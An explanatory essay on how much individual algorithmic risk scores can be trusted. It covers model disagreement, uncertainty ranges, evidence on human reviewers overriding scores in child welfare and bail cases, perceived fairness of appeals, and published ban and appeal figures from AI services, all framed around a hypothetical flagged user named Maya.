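In one study, researchers trained a model on 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days, and then retrained it repeatedly. The retrained models gave a patient whose original risk was 0.2 a risk between 0.15 and 0.25. When the researchers repeated this with only 500 of the patients, 35 of whom died, the range for a patient with an original risk of 0.2 was about 0 to 0.8. The C statistic was 0.80 for the model trained on all the patients and 0.82 for the one trained on 500, so by that measure the unstable model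 looked slightly better.

Models retrained with the same method agree more closely as data increases, but they all share the choices that the method keeps fixed, such as which risk factors to use. Stern describes an earlier study by Steyerberg and colleagues, who applied four published formulas to the same 40,830 patients. Pairs of formulas agreed poorly, scoring between 0.33 and 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The formulas used different risk factors, so retraining any one of them would not have shown how much it disagreed with the others.

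The modelling technique matters too. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five kinds of model on the same 6,087 patients and six risk factors. All had leg symptoms that suggested a blood clot in a deep vein, and 1,146 had one. Across the models, the equivalent of the C statistic for yes-or-no outcomes ranged from 0.81 to 0.84.

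Five models gave one patient probabilities of a clot ranging from 0.03 to 0.37, but the 0.03 came from a random forest that was badly calibrated and the least accurate of the five. Two well-calibrated models gave 0.36 and 0.37. Doctors commonly use a threshold of 0.02, so all five models led to the same decision.

The three most accurate models gave another patient probabilities of 0.011, 0.012 and 0.028. These differ by less than 2 percentage points, but they fall on both sides of the threshold. This second kind of disagreement is more useful to someone challenging a decision.

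### Counting the people whose decision would change

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun introduced two measures of predictive multiplicity for yes-or-no decisions in 2020, and applied them to predictions of reoffending. Start with the model in use, *h*₀, and let *S* be the set of competing models whose error rate is within some small margin of its own. For *n* people with features *x*₁ to *xₙ*:

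- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom *at least one* model in *S* gives a different decision from *h*₀.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose decision would change if the company replaced *h*₀ with *a single* model from *S*.

Suppose Maya's company has 1,000 users and three models that compete with the one it uses. Switching to the first would change the decisions for 40 users, the second for 60, and the third for 50. Some users are counted more than once in those figures, and 120 different users would be affected by at least one switch. Discrepancy, the largest share of decisions that a single switch would change, is 60/1,000, or 6%. Ambiguity, the share that at least one switch would change, is 120/1,000, or 12%. If Maya is one of the 120, her suspension depended on which model the company picked.

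Ambiguity can rise but not fall as the set grows. For the same users, a company that tries three alternative models may report a low figure, while a critic who tries 3,000 may report a high one. The margin also matters, because a looser one lets in worse models. Anyone who quotes either measure should state how they built the set.

The Reconcile procedure tries to make two conflicting models agree by correcting whichever one is wrong about the people they disagree on. It had only been studied in theory until Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it on five public datasets in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. The datasets include the COMPAS data on reoffending, German credit records, and census data on income. The researchers built pairs of models by changing the technique, the training examples or the features. A pair qualified if the models' squared errors were within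 0.05 of each other and their scores differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people.

Across 4,517 runs, Reconcile never took more than seven rounds, while the theorem's limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The models became more accurate, and their disagreement fell to zero in nearly every case, which is much better than the theorem guarantees. But disagreement counted as zero when no two scores for the same person were more than 0.2 apart, so one model could still give Maya 0.8 and the other 0.6.

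Another concern is that some datasets are small. The German credit data covers 1,000 people, and Behzad and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset to make the corrections. That leaves 200 people, and 5% of them is ten. Reconcile splits those ten by which model gives the higher score, so a correction could be based on the results of about five people.

They also combined larger sets of models by reconciling them one after another, and found that the order affected the result. On one income dataset, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On COMPAS, ambiguity and discrepancy among the reconciled models could differ by more than 0.1 between orders. Reconciling models this way means choosing an order instead of a model, and that choice may be just as hard to justify to the person concerned.

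Behzad and colleagues also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling it with a worse one preserves much of that accuracy. The proof requires the group to make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population, where ε is the gap that counts as disagreement and α is the share of people on whom the models may still disagree. With their settings of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that is √0.95, or about 97% of the population. No minority is that large, so the theorem guarantees nothing for minority groups at those settings, although the accuracy may still carry over in practice.

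### Asking a language model more than once

A company might instead give a language model Maya's requests and ask it for the probability that she is malicious. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the number can change from one run to the next. Suppose the company enters the same prompt 20 times and gets 0.6 ten times, 0.8 five times and 0.9 five times. Half of the runs reach its threshold of 0.8, so if the company had run the prompt only once, Maya would have had about a 50% chance of being suspended. The average of the 20 runs is 0.725, which is below the threshold.

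The company can turn off the random choice and get the same number nearly every time, but this only hides the problem if a small change in the wording would have produced a different number. One way to check is to ask the opposite question in a separate run. If the model gives a 0.8 probability that Maya is malicious and a 0.5 probability that she is not, at least one number is wrong, because the two add up to 1.3 instead of 1. This is one of the few tests that can expose an error in a single person's case without anyone knowing what she did, although it does not show which number is wrong.

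A model that passes all these checks may still be badly calibrated, and only confirmed results for many people can reveal that.

### The dispute over a margin of error for one person

Variation between models is different from a margin of error around one person's true risk, though the two are easily confused. A long dispute about violence prediction shows the difference. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. Of the 618 violent offenders in its data, 192 were violent again. The fifth category had 116 members, 41 of whom (35%) reoffended.

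They calculated intervals with a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of people and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For the group, *n* is 116 and the interval is 27% to 44%. To get an interval for one member, they kept *p* at 0.35 and set *n* to 1, which gave 3% to 91%. They concluded that such margins made the test results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

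Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that the second interval is itself meaningless. A rate of 0.35 with *n* = 1 would require 0.35 of a person to reoffend. The formula also doesn't give 95% confidence for a sample this small. If the true rate is 20%, there is a 20% chance that the one person observed reoffends. The interval then runs from 21% to 100% and misses the true rate, so it contains the true rate only 80% of the time.

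Imrey and Dawid's main objection is that the formula always estimates the rate in the group, whatever the value of *n*. The interval from 3% to 91% shows how little we would know about the group if we had seen almost none of it. It does not measure how much the members differ from one another. We cannot learn that from data with only one result per person, for the reason given in the two-world argument. Imrey and Dawid therefore say that no valid interval for one offender's own risk is possible unless someone can observe that person repeatedly, as doctors can with migraines or seizures.

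They are right about the calculation, but Hart, Michie and Cooke were right to worry about how a court would read the number. A judge who hears "35%, with a margin of 27% to 44%" may well think that this defendant's risk lies in that range, when the margin applies only to the group's rate. With 100,000 offenders, the margin would shrink to a fraction of a percentage point but still wouldn't give a range for the defendant's own risk. Imrey and Dawid suggest calling such figures "individualized" rather than individual, because they come from a group chosen to match the person.

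The critics go too far in calling the tools useless. If courts can distinguish groups with high rates of violence from groups with low rates, they can prevent some violence and detain fewer harmless people, even if nobody knows any one person's risk. A psychologist's opinion could not provide the precise individual risk that the critics demand either.

Imrey and Dawid's recalculation also illustrates predictive multiplicity. The group intervals become narrower if one assumes that risk rises smoothly from each category to the next. For the fifth category, the smoothed interval is 27% to 35%, centred on about 31%, and the observed rate of 35.3% is just outside it. In the top category, all nine offenders reoffended, but the smoothed interval is 76% to 89%. Borrowing information from neighbouring categories is sensible when some have only nine or 11 members, but it is a modelling choice. It lowers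 the estimate for an offender in the fifth category from 35% to about 31% without any new facts.

### What a disagreement proves

If a second model gives Maya 0.4, she has shown that the 0.8 comes partly from decisions the company's staff made about data, features and technique, and that they could have decided differently without losing accuracy. This doesn't show that 0.8 is wrong, because the second model might be wrong instead, or both might be.

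When two models often disagree, there is also a better one within reach. Let *a* and *b* be their scores for a person and *y* the result (1 or 0). Then

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *y*)² = ½(*a* − *y*)² + ½(*b* − *y*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)².

Averaging two models' scores gives a squared error lower than the average of their separate squared errors by a quarter of the mean squared gap between the scores. In Lemeshow's comparison, the mean squared gap was about 0.029 (the gap had a standard deviation of 0.17 and a mean of 0.01), so averaging the two formulas would have cut the squared error by about 0.007. A company with two equally accurate models that often disagree can't defend either as the best it could do. On the crime data that Behzad and colleagues used, plain averaging was more accurate than their repeated use of Reconcile.

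Averaging the models' estimates improves accuracy across many people, but it may not for Maya. The average of 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.6, which could be further from the truth than one of the two estimates.

Models can also agree and still be wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, most of the 19 techniques made the same mistake about patients who left early. A majority vote would have given a patient a risk that was too low, and the agreement would have made it look more reliable.

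### A second model, repeated runs and a range

Maya can reasonably ask the company to score her with a second model of similar accuracy. In a medical precedent that Stern cites, researchers compared two breast cancer risk estimates for 491 women with a family history of the disease. The correlation was only 0.55, and the researchers suggested that giving women both estimates might be the best option. An overseer should choose the second model, and set the standard of accuracy, before anyone sees Maya's new score. If people could try 50 models and submit the lowest score, almost anyone near the threshold would win their challenge.

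She can also ask for repeated runs. For a trained classifier, that means retraining it on resampled data, which only the company or someone with its data can do. Repeated runs of a language model take much less work, since they involve only repeating and rewording the prompt.

The company could then report a range along with the score, as some tools already do. Dawid notes that the violence-risk program COVR, for example, puts a range of 20% to 32% around its estimate of 26%. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that medical models in general indicate their uncertainty. One of their examples is a heart attack patient with an estimated risk of 24% and a range of about 8% to 58%. Such a range shows how much the estimate could change with different training data. It is not a range for the patient's own true risk,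 and it doesn't reflect the choice of technique and risk factors unless the company varies those too.

Riley and colleagues don't want doctors to volunteer these ranges to every patient, because the ranges can be confusing and may cause anxiety. Those reasons are weaker when someone is appealing and has asked for the range. Riley's group also warns that ranges tend to be wider for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, which may include Maya if few security testers appear in the company's data.

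The width of the range matters less than whether it includes the threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a 10% threshold for statins. A range of 30% to 95% may be acceptable, since every value in it leads to the same decision, while a range of 5% to 30% may not be. The company should therefore also report the share of retrained models that would have changed the decision. In the study that used only 500 heart attack patients, some people with a score of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of scoring below a threshold of 0.1 under a retrained model.

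When a person's estimate is close to the threshold, the decision can even depend on how the company summarises the runs. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would want a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gives him 5.1%, but the average over the retrained versions is 4.7%.

Maya's score equals the company's threshold of 0.8. Suppose 200 retrained models score her between 0.66 and 0.90, with 110 of them below 0.8. The company could hardly claim that its data clearly supported suspending her. A user who scores 0.97, with a range of 0.93 to 0.99, could not object on those grounds. Since the two expected costs are equal at the threshold, the company would lose little by keeping Maya's account open for a few days while it asks her client whether the work was authorised.

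## What happens when a human reviewer checks a score

Instead of auditing its model, the company could ask an employee to review Maya's case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin trusted this safeguard, accepting risk scores in sentencing because judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined policy submissions on contesting algorithmic decisions and found that few considered whether existing methods, including human review, would suit such decisions.

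Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers can tell wrong scores from right ones. A reviewer who overrides scores at random will clear some harmless people but also some malicious ones.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score to help with each decision. A program estimates the probability that the authorities will later remove each child from home and the probability that somebody will report the child again. It converts these probabilities to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the program labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

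Some of these scores were wrong because a software fault made database queries return zeros in place of real information about a family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen; the two were mostly identical or close. They studied 11,802 referrals, leaving out cases without a score and cases where the workers had no choice.

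| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score shown was 11–15, but should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score shown was 11–15, and was correct or too high | About 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. The investigations supported their judgment. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the rest.

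Maya says her score is too high, and the results for inflated scores are less encouraging. Across most of the range, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They clearly distinguished between the two only among the highest scores, and even there they investigated 57% of the families who had been given the mandatory label by mistake. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since workers had to consider more than the score.

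The workers took the score into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but the share investigated among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. Their corrections of the score's mistakes would not show this on their own, because a worker who ignored the score would also appear to correct it, often reaching the right answer from the phone call alone.

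De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the correct information was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. The study could not test either explanation. Some scores changed on recalculation because the records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator, so the recalculated scores may include a little hindsight.

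The fault was also unusually easy to catch because the right inputs were on another screen. If Maya's score is wrong because somebody else's requests were logged as hers, a reviewer with the original records could catch the error the same way. The Allegheny results are much weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would catch the error if the model had the right data but misjudged security testers.

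### Judging overrides when some outcomes are missing

Bail judges are harder to evaluate because no one can observe how the people they detain would have behaved if released. Judges also differ in leniency. A judge who releases only the safest-looking half of defendants will usually see less misconduct than one who releases nearly everyone, even if both assess risk equally well.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommended detention for those who scored 6. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

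Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. For judge *j*, the effect of using discretion is

Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *M*ₛ₍*ⱼ*₎,

where *Mⱼ* is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released and *M*ₛ₍*ⱼ*₎ is the rate among the people the algorithm would have released. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of 0. A positive Δ means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct.

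The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the misconduct rate under the algorithm, *M*ₛ₍*ⱼ*₎, has to be estimated. The estimate is possible because the court's rota assigns judges to cases almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose 80% of all defendants score 4 or less. Judge A releases 80% of these low scorers, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. Judge B releases 90% of them, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. If this trend continues in a straight line, the rate would be 18% for a judge who released all the low scorers, as the algorithm would. If Judge C also releases 80% of all defendants but chooses different people, and 21% of them commit misconduct, Judge C's discretion has added 3 percentage points.

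In the real data, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people. A company's reviewers might react similarly in the week after a serious cyberattack.

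These explanations are tentative. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. Each judge had about 610 cases on average, which Angelova and colleagues say was generally too few to identify reliably which judges were good. A company would have the same trouble picking out its best reviewers from a few hundred cases each.

Overrides can also change who is harmed by mistakes. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, a tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges prevented some of that harm by departing from it.

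### A randomized trial of showing the score

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm acting alone, while a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing a score improves a judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for everyone but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. With or without the PSA, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

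The percentages below are calculated from the counts for 1,891 cases published in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge required it when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required it when the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% |
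| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

Seeing the score moved the judge's decisions towards the recommendations without changing the total amount of bail. To tell whether the decisions became more accurate, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake: releasing somebody who went on to commit a crime, and requiring bail from somebody who would not have committed one if released on a signature. Nobody can observe the second kind directly.

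Random assignment lets researchers measure the *change* in unnecessary bail, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. If the judge releases more of these people when the score is shown, the judge must be requiring bail from fewer of them. In Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts, people released on a signature who committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%.

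Overall, mistakes fell by a little under 2 points, but a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so this is not clear evidence of a benefit. A trial of this size could still have missed a moderate one. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a method that also adjusts for differences between the defendants, and found no sign that seeing the score made the judge's overrides more accurate.

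They also found that following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for the 62 judges, because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. In Dane County, the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in only about 25%, so the extra unnecessary bail could come from a low threshold even if the PSA ranks people well. Similarly, if a reviewer at Maya's company reopened most accounts that scored just above 0.8, the reviewer might be correcting the threshold rather than the scores.

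Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and had it make the bail decisions. It too required more unnecessary bail than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, and it did not see the police account the judge had read, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model with the whole file would perform as a reviewer. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a newer randomized trial of the PSA in Utah, instead uses generative AI to extract information from the police statements so that the statistical analysis can account for it.

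### Recommendations and pressure

A recommendation can influence a reviewer separately from the score behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

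Public pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed. A reviewer at Maya's company who expects to get in trouble for reopening a dangerous account, but not for leaving a harmless one closed, has a reason to confirm the flag.

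### Whether an appeal seems fair

Experiments on appeal procedures mostly measure what people think of the procedures rather than how many errors the procedures correct. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional bank's decision to refuse a loan to a customer called Kim. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether Kim could contest the result.

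The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight made no detectable difference, although 75 participants asked in their written comments for more human involvement. Even with an appeal, participants thought on balance that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal.

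Results on appeals are inconsistent. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against content moderation decisions in a large online experiment. According to Yurrita and colleagues, none of the forms made the decisions seem fairer.

*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) investigates why people generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. The preference was stronger among people who had a stronger desire for control over their lives, and participants valued interaction partly because it let them influence the reviewer. This preference is understandable, but it isn't evidence that human review is accurate, and a malicious user would want a persuadable reviewer just as much as Maya would.

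Appeals can also fail because people do not know what to say. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, who could guess why Facebook had suspended his account because the site had a "real name" policy. Maya has only been told that she is "malicious". In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), people wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and a clear account of who was responsible. Helping people understand a decision could improve accuracy as well as satisfaction, since Maya is more likely to send the right contract if she knows which requests worried the company.

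### A procedure for reviewing Maya's 0.8

These findings suggest a procedure, but the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

| Step | In Maya's case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the evidence before seeing the score | Read the requests and write down a provisional decision | Indirect: scores and recommendations do sway decisions, but these studies did not test whether judging first improves them |
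| 2. Check the inputs | Confirm that the requests came from her account and that the log is complete | The natural experiment in Allegheny County |
| 3. Look for facts the model lacked | Ask her client to confirm the contract | Mixed: some reviewers use such facts well and many do not |
| 4. Compare confirmed past cases | Find out how many testers with similar scores were malicious | Reasonable on statistical grounds, but untested in these studies |
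| 5. Record the decision and the reasons | State which fact justified keeping or lifting the suspension | Mostly reasonable; some indirect evidence |

One weakness of judging first is that the reviewer knows somebody flagged the account. The company could mix in some unflagged accounts so that reviewers can infer less from a case being in the queue. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer. In a laboratory study described in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The reviewer should therefore look at the score afterwards and explain any large disagreement.

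The third step needs the most care, because most of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm despite having extra information. But Angelova and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions helped radiologists only when the radiologists also had contextual information. The reviewer should look for facts that clearly separate harmless users from malicious ones and that someone else can confirm.

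Suppose the 0.8 is calibrated for people like Maya, and that 60% of the harmless users among them can produce a contract that a client confirms, compared with 2% of the malicious ones. Before the check, the odds of malice are 4 to 1. If Maya produces a confirmed contract, the odds become 4 × 0.02 to 1 × 0.60, and the probability of malice falls to about 12%. If she cannot, the odds become 4 × 0.98 to 1 × 0.40, and the probability rises to about 91%.

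This calculation works only if the model has not already used the contract. A common mistake would be for the reviewer to reread the requests that produced the 0.8, find them alarming, and count them a second time as evidence against her.

For the fourth step, the company could thoroughly investigate a random sample of past cases. Since it can't observe what suspended people would have done next, it could also reopen a random sample of lower-risk accounts and monitor them closely.

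If reviewers write down their reasons, an overseer can later check whether a particular kind of override tends to be right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable reduced their overreliance on automated advice. But the judges facing re-election followed recommendations more closely under scrutiny, and misconduct changed little. So the company should examine reasons for confirming flags as closely as reasons for lifting them.

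### Whether the findings apply to account reviewers

These studies compare totals, such as misconduct among all the people a judge released, so they cannot show that a reviewer got one person's probability right.

The results also may not apply to staff who handle thousands of account flags. The Allegheny workers could inspect the call and the family's records, while a reviewer with two minutes per account may have only a summary and a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance on automated advice, so the Allegheny results may be too optimistic for such a reviewer. The bail judges are a closer match in one respect, since they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

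The type of question also matters. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, studies of overreliance have mostly involved facts that someone could in principle check, such as a medical diagnosis, while studies of people rejecting good advice have mostly involved forecasts. Calling Maya "malicious" involves both kinds of question, so the same reviewer might too readily accept the system's account of what she did and dismiss a sound estimate of what she will do next.

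Account reviewers also face people who lie and can try again with a new account. If forged contracts become common, an unconfirmed contract will soon be very weak evidence, even if such contracts were useful when the company first tested the procedure.

The company could copy the Dane County design instead of relying on results from courts. It would show reviewers the score for a random half of flagged accounts, hide it for the rest, and track the accounts that reviewers leave open. If outcomes vary about as much as they did in Dane County, reducing the margin of error from 7 points to 1 would take roughly 100,000 flags. A service that reviews 5,000 a day would collect that many in 20 days, but would then have to wait to see what the users did.

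## What appeal records from AI and online services show

Some companies publish how many accounts they ban, how many users appeal and how many bans their reviewers reverse. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that end with the decision reversed, can be very different from the share of bans that were wrong, because few users appeal, those who do may not be typical of banned users, and reviewers make mistakes too.

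### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The table also shows the two periods in between and the rates calculated from the counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate | Reversals as share of bans |
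|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Nobody appealed about 11 million of the bans in the last row, and no one can tell from the counts how many of those were wrong. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the number of wrongful bans could be as low as 42,000 (0.4% of all bans) or as high as 11 million. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans.

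The answer depends on how likely wrongly banned users are to appeal. Assuming reviewers made no mistakes, each row below fits the published figures for early 2026 equally well.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 1% | 4.2 million | 37% |

The true number may well be below 1.2 million. A harmless user has more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of accounts, each counted as a separate ban. But somebody who tried the free version once may not bother to appeal, or may never log in again and so never find out about the ban. Anthropic's figures don't show which effect is larger.

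### When reviewers make mistakes

Let *q* be the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned users. Reviewers reverse a share *s* of those bans, and they also reverse a share *f* of the rightful ones by mistake. Then

overturn rate = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *f*.

If Anthropic's reviewers were cautious and reversed only half of the wrongful bans and 2% of the rightful ones, an overturn rate of 10.6% would mean that about 18% of the people who appealed, or 71,000, had been wrongly banned, and that half of them still were. If the reviewers were generous and reversed 90% of wrongful bans and 10% of rightful ones, the same rate would mean that only about 0.7% of appeals, or 2,700, came from wrongly banned users, and that nearly all the 42,000 reversals were mistakes.

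Reviewers who rely heavily on the system's score will tend to be like the cautious group, because they will confirm many of its errors.

### Why the overturn rate tripled

Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic may have been making more wrongful bans, or its reviewers may have become better or more generous. The kinds of ban may also have changed.

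Anthropic (2025) gave breaches of its usage policy as the only ground for bans in early 2025. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. According to Gizmodo, the company announced in December 2025 that Claude would start flagging users who seemed to be under 18 and that their accounts would be deactivated automatically.

The rise in the overturn rate could have nothing to do with suspected misuse. If one in ten of the appeals in early 2026 came from adults whom Anthropic had mistaken for minors, and reviewers reversed 76% of those bans after seeing proof of age, the rate for all other appeals could have stayed at 3.3%. Anthropic doesn't break its figures down by the reason for the ban, so outsiders can't check this.

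Appeals can also come months after a ban, so an appeal in January may concern a ban from the previous autumn. Anthropic reports how many appeals it received but not how many it had decided. If reviewers had decided only 200,000 of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be 21%. Such a backlog is possible, since the company warns users that its replies are slower than normal.

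### What a random audit would add

Anthropic could learn much more by investigating a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If it found 100 wrongful bans in a sample of 1,000, the estimated rate among all 11 million would be 10%, give or take about 2 percentage points, or roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million wrongful bans. If it found none, the rate would very likely be below 0.3%, or 33,000 accounts. The company received 398,000 appeals in the same period, so another 1,000 cases would add little to its work, even if each took much longer than an ordinary appeal.

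The sample has to be random. If staff choose cases that look doubtful, or only cases from users who complained on social media, they bring back the problem the audit was meant to solve. The company should also sample each kind of ban separately, because a ban based on a user's location is much easier to check than one based on the user's intentions.

Auditors' mistakes matter most when wrongful bans are rare. If auditors wrongly clear 2% of rightful bans, they will report 220,000 wrongful bans even when there are none. To measure this error rate, the company could mix in accounts whose misuse is beyond doubt and count how many the auditors clear.

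Auditors who read only the company's logs would also miss facts that only the user has. In Maya's case, they would see requests about breaking into a computer system but not the contract that authorised the break-in. The auditors should write to the users in the sample and invite evidence, and the company should report how many don't reply.

An audit can also test a claim about the threshold. If Maya's company says it bans only users with calibrated scores of 0.8 or more, at most about 20% of its bans should be wrong, so finding that 30% were wrong would contradict that claim.

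Companies have a financial reason to want this information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic misjudged some of those customers, stricter enforcement will drive away customers it had no reason to lose.

### How a banned user appeals

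Detection of violations often starts with software. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the classifiers used for this are Claude models prompted or trained for the task. The table shows what happens after a ban, based on the help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The user finds an appeal form on logging in | The user gets an email with an appeal link |
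| Possible reasons | Repeated breaches of the usage policy, an unsupported location, or a breach of the terms of service | Breaches of the usage policies or terms, ignored warnings, a suspected break-in, or failure to verify identity |
| Evidence requested | The user's answers on the form | Account identifiers, context for the usage, dates of any suspected break-in, details of unauthorised charges, and steps taken to fix the problem |
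| Reviewer | The safeguards team | "Our team" |
| Time | No deadline | No deadline; "as promptly as possible" |

A person can know the possible reasons for a decision without knowing which one applied. In the forum post *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user quoted an OpenAI notice that mentioned activity "not permitted under our policies" but did not identify it. A security tester who received that notice would have to guess which of perhaps hundreds of requests to explain.

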